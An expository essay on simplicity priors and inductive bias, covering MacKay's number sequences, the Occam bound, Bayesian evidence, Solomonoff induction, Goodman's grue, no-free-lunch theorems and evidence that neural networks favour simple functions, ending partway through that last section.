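# Simplicity priors in human and machine learning, and what they mean for aligned generalisation

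## What are an inductive bias and a simplicity prior?

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner, whether a person, a statistical procedure or a neural network, favour one rule over another when both fit the data equally well. A simplicity prior is an inductive bias that gives simple rules a higher probability than complicated ones before the learner sees any data. It is a mathematical version of Occam's razor, the maxim that one should accept the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Inductive bias matters for AI alignment, the effort to get AI systems to pursue what their developers or users intend, because developers can show a system only finitely many examples of what they want. How the system behaves in other situations depends partly on its inductive bias.

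### Two rules for one set of examples

MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, asks how the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11 continues. One candidate rule is "add 4". Another takes the current number x and computes −x³/11 + 9x²/11 + 23/11.

| Current number | Observed next number | "Add 4" | Cubic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 7 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 11 | not yet seen | 15 | −19.9 |

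Most people answer 15, but the first three rows support that answer no more than they support −19.9. A fifth number would eliminate at least one of the two rules, but some more complicated formula would fit all five numbers, and the same is true of any finite list.

When every answer is yes or no, we can count the rules that fit the data. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, study functions that take seven bits and return one bit, so there are 128 possible inputs. After a learner has seen the right answers for 64 of them, there are still 2⁶⁴ functions, about 2 × 10¹⁹, that match everything it has seen. If it picks among these at random, it does no better than chance on the other 64 inputs, because for each matching function that returns 1 on an unseen input, another returns 0 there and agrees with it everywhere else.

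Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem extends the point to every learner. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) restate it in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* as the claim that all learners have the same accuracy on unseen examples, 50%, when averaged over every possible yes-or-no problem. So a learner that beats chance on some problems must do worse than chance on others. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) takes the lesson to be that every learning algorithm needs restrictive assumptions, which make it succeed in some circumstances and fail in others.

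Generalisation is what a learner does on inputs it was not trained on. A hypothesis is a candidate rule, and the hypothesis space is the set of rules the learner can consider. In *Bayesian models as tools for exploring inductive biases*, Griffiths shows how much this set affects generalisation by fitting three kinds of function to noisy points from a quadratic curve. Straight lines cannot follow the curve. Eighth-degree polynomials pass close to every point, but with only ten points, their predictions vary widely from one sample to the next. Quadratics do best here because the true curve is quadratic.

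Griffiths also distinguishes inductive bias from statistical bias, the gap between a method's average prediction and the truth. Inductive bias is a property of the learner and, unlike statistical bias, does not change when the truth does. For example, a procedure that fits straight lines will return a straight line whatever the true relationship is.

A crude way to give a learner an inductive bias is to restrict its hypothesis space. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues instead for a soft inductive bias, where the learner keeps every hypothesis available but favours some over others. His running example is a high-order polynomial trained with a heavier penalty on the coefficient of each successive power. The penalty pushes the fit towards a line when the data lie on one, but the polynomial can still use the higher powers when a line doesn't fit the data.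 A simplicity prior is a soft inductive bias.

### One Bayesian update

Bayes' rule combines such preferences with data. The prior is the probability a learner gives a hypothesis before seeing the data. The likelihood is the probability of the data if that hypothesis is true. Multiplying the two for each hypothesis, then rescaling the products so that they sum to one, gives the posterior, which is the probability of each hypothesis after seeing the data.

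MacKay works this through for the number sequence. He compares two families of rules, arithmetic progressions and cubics, and gives them equal priors, say one half each. An arithmetic progression needs a starting number and a step. If each can be any whole number from −50 to 50, there are 101 × 101 combinations. Only one produces −1, 3, 7, 11, so the probability of the data under this family is about 0.0001.

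The cubic family needs the same starting number and three fractions. MacKay lets each fraction have a numerator from −50 to 50 and a denominator from 1 to 50, so there are 5,050 ways to write each one. Four of those ways give −1/11, four give 9/11 and two give 23/11. The probability of the data under the cubic family is then 1/101 × 4/5,050 × 4/5,050 × 2/5,050, or about 2.5 × 10⁻¹². The equal priors cancel, so the posterior odds are about forty million to one in favour of the arithmetic progression. If the prior odds had instead favoured cubics by a thousand to one, the posterior odds would still favour the arithmetic progression by about forty thousand to one.

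The two probabilities that MacKay compares are called Bayesian evidence, or marginal likelihood, which is the probability a model assigns to the data, averaged over all its parameter settings. His calculation includes no explicit penalty for cubics. The cubic family has lower evidence because it can produce so many different sequences that it assigns little probability to this one.

We can also do the calculation one rule at a time. "Start at −1 and add 4" and the particular cubic in the table both fit the data perfectly, so both have a likelihood of 1. The whole factor of forty million then comes from the prior over individual rules. Mingard and colleagues describe neural networks this way. A function has likelihood 1 if it matches every training example and 0 otherwise, so only the prior distinguishes between the functions that match.

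### Counting bits

A simplicity prior needs a measure of simplicity. The most general one is description length, the number of bits it takes to state an object in a chosen language. Suppose one 64-bit string is "01" repeated 32 times and another records 64 flips of a fair coin. You could describe the first as "01, 32 times", but you would have to list every digit of the second. The first string therefore has a much shorter description in any language with a short way of saying "repeat".

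The saving is small at 64 bits, since "01 x 32" already takes 56 bits at eight bits a character. It is clearer for longer strings. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald (2004) gives the example of a 10,000-bit string that repeats "0001", which a one-line program of about forty characters, or roughly 350 bits, can print. He also describes a string whose only pattern is that it has about four times as many zeros as ones. This statistical regularity still allows the string to be compressed to a little under three quarters of its original length.

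Coin flips can form a pattern by luck, but this is rare because there are too few short programs to produce most strings. By Goldblum and colleagues' bound, at most one string in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more, and each further bit halves that maximum.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that produces it in a fixed general-purpose programming language. No program can compute this number for every string, so researchers use compression software, which gives an upper limit. The number depends on the language, but Grünwald notes that switching languages changes it by no more than a constant, however long the string.

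If each bit of a program is chosen by coin flip, a particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2⁻ᴸ. The standard simplicity prior gives this probability to a hypothesis whose description is L bits long, so every extra bit halves it. A 30-bit rule starts out about a million times less probable than a 10-bit rule, but the two become equally probable after the longer rule correctly predicts 20 bits of data and the shorter one gives only even odds on each.

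The conversion works in both directions, since any probability P corresponds to a length of −log₂ P bits. On MacKay's assumptions, "start at −1 and add 4" takes about 13 bits and the cubic about 39. Sterkenburg warns that "simple" is relative to a way of describing things, just as "probable" is relative to a probability distribution. Almost any prior is a simplicity prior in some language, and the claim that a learner prefers simple rules has content only if somebody fixes the language beforehand.

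Real data contain errors, and a rule that reproduces every error is seldom the one we want. The minimum description length principle deals with this by charging for both the rule and its mistakes. In the two-part version that Grünwald describes, the best hypothesis H for data D is the one that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits for the rule and L(D|H) the number of bits for the data once the rule is known.

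Suppose that two digits in the string of 64 are wrong, and that "repeat 01" takes 15 bits. Naming a wrong position takes 6 bits, because 2⁶ = 64, so the rule and its two corrections take 27 bits, against 64 for copying the string out. The rule is still shorter than the copy with eight errors, at 63 bits, but not with nine, at 69. (A real code would need a few more bits to say how many errors there are.) Minimising the sum L(H) + L(D|H) maximises the posterior, since L(H) and L(D|H) are the prior and the likelihood expressed in bits. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) dates the principle to a 1978 paper by Jorma Rissanen, while MacKay credits Wallace and Boulton in 1968.

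### Four things that researchers call simplicity

Description length is only one of the properties that researchers call simplicity. They also call a model simple if it has few or inflexible parameters, if its output changes little when the input changes slightly, or if a network learns it early in training. These properties often occur together, but when they don't, evidence that a learner prefers one of them is little reason to think it prefers the others.

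Counting parameters is the oldest way to measure a model's simplicity, and it can fail completely. *Real numbers, data science and chaos* (Boué, 2019) builds a smooth formula with one adjustable number that can reproduce any dataset by storing the data in that number's digits. Fifty values at 8 bits each need a parameter with 400 bits of precision, so the model's description is as long as the data. The model compresses nothing, and Boué does not expect it to generalise.

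Using the Bayesian evidence avoids this mistake because it depends on more than the number of parameters. MacKay shows that the evidence is roughly the model's best fit multiplied by an "Occam factor", the fraction of the parameter's initial range that remains plausible given the data. If one setting in a hundred remains plausible, the factor is 1/100. For Boué's formula it would be around 2⁻⁴⁰⁰. Conversely, Wilson's penalised polynomial may have well over a hundred coefficients and still end up as a straight line. Wilson adds that the evidence can favour polynomials of arbitrarily high order, provided the prior keeps the higher coefficients close to zero. A well-known textbook had concluded that the evidence favours intermediate orders, and Wilson attributes this to a prior that treated all the coefficients alike.

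Sensitivity is defined for functions that take a string of bits and return yes or no. At a given input, it is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone. The average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, liken this average to smoothness and usually divide it by the input length so that it runs from 0 to 1.

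The majority function on three bits returns 1 if most of the bits are 1. No single flip changes the answer at 000 or 111, and two flips change it at each of the other six inputs, so the average sensitivity is 12/8, or 1.5 answer-changing flips per input. Parity, which returns 1 if the number of 1s is odd, has an average sensitivity of 3 because every flip changes the answer. The gap widens as inputs get longer. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) shows that for n bits the average sensitivity of parity is n, the maximum, while that of majority grows only about as fast as the square root of n.

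Parity can be defined in one line, yet its normalised sensitivity is 1, the maximum. A function drawn at random very probably has no description much shorter than its full table of answers, but its normalised sensitivity is only about 1/2. Bhattamishra and colleagues note that low sensitivity implies low Kolmogorov complexity, but that a function with low Kolmogorov complexity can have high sensitivity.

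Many other simple functions are as sensitive as parity. In *On the distribution of sensitivities of symmetric Boolean functions*, Butler, Sasao and Nagayama (2023) study functions whose answer depends only on how many 1s the input contains. Such a function on n bits can be described by a table of n + 1 answers instead of 2ⁿ. Most of these functions still have the largest possible sensitivity, measured at the most sensitive input, and Butler and colleagues conclude that sensitivity is of limited use as a measure of their complexity.

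How early a network learns a rule depends on both the rule and the training. Networks sometimes learn less sensitive functions earlier. When Bhattamishra and colleagues trained networks on 40-bit strings with random labels, the functions the networks computed became steadily more sensitive during training.

The order in which a network learns solutions need not track their description length. The standard counterexample is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, often abruptly, begins to answer new ones correctly. Researchers often study it in modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of clock faces. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) offers an intuitive account: the complexity of memorising grows with the number of examples, while the complexity of the general rule stays constant. With enough examples the general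 rule is the simpler solution, yet the network still learns it second. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024), which measures complexity by compression, fits this account. It reports that a network's complexity rises as it memorises and falls as it generalises, and that the fall never happens without regularisation, a training penalty that favours simpler solutions. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) likewise suggests that the delay may be a long period of high complexity.

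Three questions remain open. Does a preference for simple rules help a learner to generalise and, if so, on which problems? Do people and machines both have this preference, and do they find the same rules simple? If an AI system is to extend human instructions to cases they don't cover, does it have to share the human preference, or would a different one work as well?

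## Why would simpler hypotheses generalise better?

Three mathematical arguments link simplicity to generalisation. The first is based on how few short hypotheses there are, the second on the Bayesian evidence for a flexible model, and the third on the pooled predictions of every possible program. The mathematics is sound in all three, but none shows that simple hypotheses are more often true. Each argument favours the rules that people call simple only with a further assumption, either about the world or about the language used to measure simplicity.

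### The Occam bound

Suppose a learner sees m labelled examples and chooses a rule. The rule's training error is the fraction of those examples it gets wrong. Its true error is the probability that it gets a new example wrong, assuming all examples, old and new, come independently from the same source.

If you choose a rule before looking at the data, its training error will probably be close to its true error, for the same reason that a poll of a random sample is probably close to the whole population. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true error exceeds the training error by more than ε with probability at most e^(−2mε²), where m is the number of training examples. But a learner chooses its rule after looking at the data. With enough rules to choose from, one of them will fit the data by luck, just as somebody in a large enough crowd will toss ten heads in a row.

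The solution is to ration the luck. Shalev-Shwartz, in *Introduction to Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides, gives a short proof along these lines:

1. Choose d, the total probability of failure that you will accept.
2. Write every hypothesis in a binary code in which no codeword is the beginning of another. Flip a coin until the flips spell out a codeword, and a particular codeword of L bits comes up with probability 2⁻ᴸ. These probabilities therefore add up to at most 1.
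3. Allow a hypothesis of L bits a failure probability of d × 2⁻ᴸ. The chance that at least one hypothesis fails is no more than the sum of these allowances, which is at most d.
4. Set e^(−2mε²) equal to d × 2⁻ᴸ and solve for ε.

The result is the Occam bound. With probability at least 1 − d, every hypothesis in the code satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √[(L ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / 2m].

Take a rule of 100 bits, 10,000 examples and d = 0.05. Then L ln 2 is 69.3 and ln(1/d) is 3.0. Their sum divided by 20,000 is 0.0036, and the square root of that is 0.06. So there is at least a 95% chance that no 100-bit rule has a true error more than six percentage points above its training error. (Shalev-Shwartz's version has ln(2/d), which makes no difference to the second decimal place.)

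For a rule of 1,000 bits the gap is 0.19, and reducing it to 0.06 takes about 96,000 examples. Beyond about 7,200 bits the gap exceeds one half, so a perfect fit to 10,000 examples doesn't guarantee that the rule will do better than coin-flipping. For rules that make no training errors, we can get a tighter bound than Hoeffding's inequality gives. A rule with true error ε gets all m examples right with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm), and the same rationing then limits the true error of a 100-bit rule to 0.7%.

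All this comes from counting, so the bits need not measure simplicity in the ordinary sense. Suppose someone tests 100 million models on 20,000 fresh examples and keeps the best. A 27-bit number is enough to identify any one of them, however complex the model, and with d = 0.01 the bound allows a gap of about 2.4 percentage points. Goldblum and colleagues, who use this example, quote a looser figure of 3.4.

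The bound holds for any description language, as long as we choose the language before seeing the data. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) imagine a language that gives 3 bits to a rule we thought complicated and 100,000 bits to its simple rival. The bound is still valid, but it now favours the complicated rule. They conclude that there is "no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses".

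For example, suppose we give the one-bit codeword 0 to a table of a million random answers. The bound limits the gap between the table's training error and its true error to 0.014. This is correct but useless, because the table will almost certainly get about half of the training examples wrong. The bound ties a rule's true error to its training error, but whether any short rule has a low training error depends on the world. If we could choose the code after seeing the training examples, we could give the codeword 0 to a table that memorises them and is wrong everywhere else, and the bound would be false.

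*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) argues that there is a reason to prefer simple rules even before we know that the world is simple. The paper measures the simplicity of a whole class of rules by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. A class with a high VC dimension can fit almost anything, so a good fit from it is weak evidence that the rule will generalise. Unlike description length, VC dimension does not depend on how we write the rules down.

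A learner can arrange the rules in 100 nested classes, with VC dimensions from 1 to 100, and penalise each rule according to the first class that contains it. If the best rule first appears in the 25th class, the guaranteed margin of error is about half what it would be without the penalty. If it first appears in the 100th, the margin is just two or three per cent wider. The learner can usually tell which case it is in, because training error is a reliable guide for rules from the early classes. A poor fit there is a reason to start again with different classes.

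This justifies simplicity as a strategy, whether or not the truth is simple, but the learner must still decide which classes come first. The philosopher John Norton objects that appeals to simplicity only stand in for background facts about the subject, and that an ordering of curves helps only if it matches those facts. Sterkenburg accepts that the guarantees are stronger when the ordering matches, but replies that the penalty is worth having even when we are unsure whether it does. I think this reply is right about the penalty, but it gives no reason to choose one ordering over another.

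Both results also assume that new examples come from the same source as the old ones. If the source changes, neither guarantee applies, and a short rule that fitted the old examples perfectly can fail completely on the new ones.

### What evidence penalises

MacKay's arithmetic progressions have higher Bayesian evidence than his cubics because the evidence averages a model's predictions over all its parameter settings. A coin shows more clearly how this penalises flexible models, and how data can overcome the penalty. One model is that the coin is fair, and the other is that its probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Before any flips, the second model gives each possible number of heads in ten flips the same probability, 1/11.

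| Heads in ten flips | Fair coin | Unknown bias | Evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.6% | 9.1% | Fair coin, 2.7 to 1 |
| 7 | 11.7% | 9.1% | Fair coin, 1.3 to 1 |
| 8 | 4.4% | 9.1% | Unknown bias, 2.1 to 1 |
| 9 | 1.0% | 9.1% | Unknown bias, 9.3 to 1 |

In the row for seven heads, setting the flexible model's probability of heads to 0.7 gives this result a probability of 26.7%, a much better fit than the fair coin achieves. But most of the model's other settings predict seven heads badly, and its average over all settings is only 9.1%, which is lower than the fair coin's probability. With eight or nine heads, the fit improves enough that the flexible model does better than the fair coin even after averaging.

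Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) compare a more extreme pair of models in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*. One is a straight line through the origin, with a single coefficient, and the other is a polynomial with a hundred coefficients. Both can reproduce data that lie on such a line, but when their coefficients are drawn at random from the same prior, the straight-line model is far more likely to generate those data.

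The penalty is for flexibility, and a theory with complicated equations can still be inflexible. Lotfi and colleagues mention an analysis of the irregularities in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain by an undiscovered planet, orbital debris or a change to Newton's law of gravity. General relativity has harder equations than Newton's theory, but it had much higher evidence than any of these explanations because it could not have accommodated a different orbit.

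However, high evidence does not guarantee good predictions. Suppose a coin has a 90% chance of landing heads, and ten flips give nine heads. A model that fixes the probability of heads at 70% gives nine heads a probability of 12.1%, against 9.1% under the unknown-bias model, so the fixed model has higher evidence. But it still gives heads a probability of 70% on the next flip, while the unknown-bias model, updated on the data, gives 83%, which is closer to the true 90%.

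Lotfi and colleagues explain this by writing the evidence as a product of the probabilities the model assigns to each data point given all the earlier ones. A model that starts out vague predicts the first points poorly, which lowers its evidence even if it learns quickly. In their experiments, evidence and accuracy on new data were sometimes negatively correlated across neural network architectures. They regard evidence as the right tool for judging which prior model produced the data, but a poor one for judging which trained model will predict best.

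The calculation also depends on the prior odds, since it doesn't show that fair coins are common. Someone who began with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the unknown-bias model would still favour it by 37 to 1 after seeing five heads in ten tosses.

### Solomonoff's mixture

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a learner that would include every model a computer could run, so nobody would need to pick the models by hand. It predicts the next bit in a sequence of 0s and 1s by taking a weighted average of the probabilities given by every computable predictor. In the version that favours simplicity, a predictor whose program is L bits long starts with a weight of about 2⁻ᴸ. After each bit, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the predictors that gave that bit a high probability.

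If predictor i has initial weight w(i) and gives a whole sequence x the probability μᵢ(x), then the mixture gives it

ξ(x) = w(1)μ₁(x) + w(2)μ₂(x) + …

We can compare predictors by giving each one a penalty of −log₂ p bits whenever it assigned probability p to the bit that came up. The penalty is almost zero for a confident correct prediction and one bit for an even guess. A predictor's penalties add up to −log₂ of the probability it assigned to the whole sequence.

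Sterkenburg's chapter on Solomonoff induction proves the main result in one line. Every term in the sum is positive or zero, so ξ(x) is at least w(i)μᵢ(x) for every i. Taking logarithms, the mixture's total log loss exceeds predictor i's by at most −log₂ w(i). This bound on the excess, called the mixture's regret, doesn't depend on the length of the sequence. If some 100-bit program predicts an infinite sequence perfectly, the mixture loses at most 100 bits over the whole sequence, so it can give the correct bit a probability of one half or less at most 100 times.

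No computer can run this mixture, though. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the essential argument in 1963, in a criticism of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a logic of induction. Suppose that some program P eventually learns to predict every computable sequence. A second program could then build an endless sequence one bit at a time, by running P on the bits so far and adding a next bit to which P gives a probability of one half or less. The sequence is computable because a program generates it, but P never learns to predict it, which contradicts the assumption.

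Leonid Levin, who made the theory rigorous, relaxed the requirement that everything be computable. In his version, a general-purpose computer is fed random bits, and the probability of a sequence is the chance that the output begins with it. We can approximate this probability from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer. A prediction, however, is the ratio of two such probabilities. Our approximations to the ratio converge, but we can never tell how close they are. As Sterkenburg points out, we would have to stop somewhere to predict anything. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the result is an ordinary program, and Putnam's construction defeats it.

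Sterkenburg rejects enthusiasts' claim that Solomonoff's theory provides a foundation for Occam's razor, even setting aside the problem of computability. The proof of the regret bound requires only that every predictor has some positive weight. If we gave a 100-bit program the weight 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰ and a 5,000-bit program the weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the mixture would still have constant regret relative to each, but the constant would now be smaller for the longer program. The mixture is reliable because it includes every computable hypothesis.

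The link with short programs isn't essential to the construction either. Levin's method yields the same family of mixtures if we replace the fair coin flips with flips of a biased coin, or with many other computable sources of random bits. With a biased coin, a program's weight depends on how many 1s it contains as well as on its length.

Treating the theory as an ideal for real learners to approximate does not rule out any computable predictor. Sterkenburg argues that for any such predictor, we can choose a general-purpose computer and a time limit that make it count as an approximation. Every approximation also loses the universal reliability that made the ideal attractive.

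A preference for simplicity is unavoidable in one sense. The weights on an infinite list of hypotheses must add up to no more than 1, so they cannot stay level or keep rising (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David set the proof as an exercise). Since any language has only finitely many descriptions below a given length, sufficiently long hypotheses must all have very small weights. But any particular million-bit hypothesis could still have the largest weight.

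### Grue and the choice of language

So far we have taken the language as given. In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how much the choice of language matters by inventing the colour word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But they make different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date.

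Whether grue is more complicated than green depends on which words we start with. If we start with green and blue, grue is more complicated because its definition has to mention a date. But suppose we start with grue and bleen, where bleen means blue for objects examined before the date and green for the rest. We would then have to define green as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen". In that language, the hypothesis that emeralds are green takes longer to state than the hypothesis that they are grue, so a prior based on description length favours grue.

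A hypothesis's description length also depends on the programming language used to write it. In *The Relativity of Induction*, Muhlstein (2020) proves that for any finite set of hypotheses that fit the data so far, some general-purpose language puts their description lengths in any order we choose. So no finite amount of data can make one of these hypotheses more probable than another in every language.

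The usual defence is the invariance theorem. For any two general-purpose languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c,

where K_A and K_B stand for Kolmogorov complexity in the two languages. The constant is the length of an interpreter for B written in A. Put the interpreter in front of any program in B, and the whole thing runs in A. Since the interpreter is the same for every x, c does not grow with the string.

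Sterkenburg notes that if we fix two description languages and let a sequence grow, its complexities per bit in the two languages converge, so the choice of language matters little with enough data. But if we fix the sequence and then choose the languages, the difference in complexity can be arbitrarily large. An actual learner has a fixed amount of data, so the constant separating the two languages matters.

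Suppose the constant c is 10,000 bits, the size of a 1,250-character file. A rule that takes 100 bits in one language may then take 10,100 in the other. With 10,000 examples, the Occam bound on the gap between the rule's training error and its true error rises from 0.06 to 0.59, which is too loose to be useful. The constant can also shift the prior odds between two hypotheses. If it shifts them by 10,000 bits, a learner needs 10,000 bits of evidence in the other direction to undo the effect, and a small dataset may not contain that much.

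In practice, the languages and compression programs that researchers use come from people who already knew a great deal about the world, and none is built around grue. This point is central to Muhlstein's account, which treats evolution, culture and science as stages of one long learning process, where what is learned at each stage becomes the prior for the next. If so, a short description in a familiar language may well be a good guide, but its reliability comes from the experience that shaped the language rather than from brevity itself. This seems to me the most plausible defence of simplicity in practice. It also makes the value of a particular simplicity prior an empirical question.

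### No free lunch, and the reply from real data

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to threaten every such prior, however much experience has shaped it, but Wolpert's version averages over every possible yes-or-no problem. Goldblum and colleagues show how strange that average is. If every sequence of 0s and 1s is equally likely, then even after a learner has seen a million 1s in a row, the next digit is as likely to be 0 as 1.

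Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a version of the no-free-lunch theorem that doesn't average over problems. For any learner and any number of training examples, there is a problem on which that learner will probably do badly but which another learner would solve.

Neither version contradicts the Occam bound. If 10,000 different examples are labelled by coin flips, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of labels and fewer than 2¹⁰¹ rules of 100 bits or less, so the chance that any of these rules fits all the labels is below 2⁻⁹⁸⁹⁹. The bound still holds, but the learner has no well-fitting short rule to apply it to. Similarly, a learner that prefers short Python programs can eventually learn any rule that a Python program can express, but it needs more examples for longer programs, and no single number of examples is enough for every rule.

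Goldblum and colleagues reply that real problems are nothing like a uniform draw from all possible problems. They compressed a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes and a collection of speech recordings to 8.36 gigabytes, including the decompression program. When they shuffled the data at random, the same software compressed the collections to only 837 megabytes and 9.69 gigabytes. If the data had come from a uniform draw, the chance of compressing either collection as far as they did would be less than one in 10 to the power of a billion.

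A learner has to predict labels, so they also measured how much a dataset's labels can be compressed once the inputs are known. A trained network assigns a probability to each possible label, and a standard coding method gives short codes to the labels that the network predicts confidently and correctly. The total length also includes the compressed network and about 2.5 kilobytes of program code. For most of the tabular datasets they tried, this total was well below the length of a plain list of the labels.

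In their most striking test, Goldblum and colleagues applied image-recognition networks to data that are not images. They took tables on subjects such as airline delays and ad clicks, and turned each row into a picture by assigning each column to a pixel. Neighbouring pixels in these pictures are unrelated, so a design that looks for local visual patterns should not help, but the networks still predicted well. Goldblum and colleagues then put the networks' compressed size into a version of the Occam bound, and the maximum error it guaranteed was close to the error they measured on new rows. They conclude that a general preference for compressible rules, without any knowledge of the domain, accounts for almost all of the networks' success.

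However, the training method made these networks compressible by adjusting between 250 and 2,000 numbers that determine all the weights. The test therefore shows that short rules fit these tables and generalise, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary training would find such rules.

They also tested language models. For GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, they generated number sequences from small formulas built from addition, multiplication, whole-number division, the number 2 and the position i in the sequence. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest such formula that produces it. The probability GPT-3 gave a sequence fell exponentially as the sequence's complexity increased, and the largest version gave simple sequences more probability than much smaller versions did.

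GPT-3 could have learned its preference for simple sequences from its training text. To separate the effect of training from any preference a model starts with, Goldblum and colleagues generated sequences of 100 binary symbols with GPT-2, an earlier model, both before and after it was trained. They measured a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated.

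| Source of the sequences | Mean complexity |
|---|---|
| Uniform random choice | 98.36 |
| Untrained GPT-2, three sizes | 98.00, 97.99, 98.00 |
| Trained GPT-2, three sizes | 60.81, 48.41, 46.34 |

The difference between the untrained models and random choice is very small, less than 0.4% of the total, but with 100,000 sequences from each source it is far too large to be due to chance. Training, by contrast, cut the complexity by between 38% and 53%. On sequences of ten symbols, the untrained models did give exponentially more probability to the most repetitive ones. But repetition is a narrow kind of simplicity, and this evidence suggests that most of a language model's preference for it comes from the training data. How far simplicity explains the success of deep learning in general is still disputed.

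In a last experiment, Goldblum and colleagues tested whether preferring the simpler option improves accuracy. They blended the outputs of GoogLeNet, a small image network that does well on small datasets, and ViT, a large one that does well on big datasets, with a penalty on relying on ViT.

| Accuracy | CIFAR-10 (small) | CIFAR-100 (small) | ImageNet (large) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
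| ViT | 72.0% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| Blend with penalty | 93.9% | 72.0% | 81.1% |

The blend matched the better network on two of the datasets and scored three points below it on the other. So one flexible learner with a mild preference for the simpler option can handle both small and large datasets, for which practitioners have often chosen different models.

Together, these results show that the no-free-lunch theorems are not a practical objection to simplicity priors. Doing badly on structureless problems doesn't matter if a learner never encounters them, and the same preference for compressible rules can work in domains as different as photographs and flight delays.

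The compressibility of real datasets does not show that the world as a whole is simple. People collect a dataset when they expect to find a pattern in it, and Sterkenburg cites a textbook's suggestion that we tend to ignore the problems on which Occam's razor fails. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that no mathematical proof can establish what real datasets are generally like. Expecting future data to be as compressible as past data is itself an inductive inference, so pointing to this compressibility cannot answer a sceptic who doubts induction altogether.

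A learner also cannot tell from compressibility which short rule to adopt. A record of a thousand green emeralds compresses very well whether we describe them as green or as grue. Even if we know that some short rule fits the data and predicts further data from the same source, we don't know which of several short rules will hold when conditions change. The answer depends on which rules a particular learner finds simple, so Sterkenburg treats the discovery that neural networks have a simplicity bias as only a starting point. We would still need to know which kinds of data that bias is appropriate for.

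## Do neural networks favour simple functions?

A neural network uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to compute its output from its input, and training changes the weights until the outputs match the examples. Many networks generalise well despite having far more weights than training examples. Statisticians long expected such models to fit accidental patterns in their training data and fail on anything new. A popular explanation for why these networks generalise is that they have a built-in simplicity prior. The evidence for this is strong in small networks and much weaker in large ones.

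### Networks that can memorise noise

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and lorries. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the training labels with random ones and trained several standard networks with the same settings they used with the original labels. The table gives their results without explicit regularisation. In a fully connected network, every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next.

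| Network | Weights | New images, true labels | Training images, random labels | New images, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1.6 million | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1.4 million | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.7 million | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1.2 million | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

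Random labels are unrelated to the images, so accuracy on new images is at the chance level of 10%. But the networks memorised nearly every training label, and training took only a little longer than with the true labels. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images in 1,000 classes, an Inception network matched 95.2% of the random labels.

This rules out the idea that networks generalise because they can't express functions that generalise badly. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, that is 103,072 weights, less than a tenth as many as the networks in the table have.

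Explicit regularisation doesn't explain why networks generalise either. Randomly cropping the training images and penalising large weights raised Inception's accuracy on true labels from 85.8% to 89.1%, so most of its success had another source. Any measure that ignores the labels, such as VC dimension, also can't explain why the same network generalises when trained on true labels but not on random ones.

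The networks must therefore favour some of the functions that fit the data over others. This bias could come from the architecture, if most settings of the weights compute simple functions, or from training, if training reaches simple functions first. Researchers have found evidence for both.

### Drawing weights at random

The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes with those weights. Many settings give the same function, so random weights may produce some functions far more often than others. The probability that random weights produce a given function, before any training, serves as the network's prior over functions.

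In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) measured this prior for a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. The seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. They drew 100 million random settings of the weights. If all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice would be less than one in 10²², but some functions came up many times. The network could also express the others, since it learned all 1,000 functions they picked uniformly at random.

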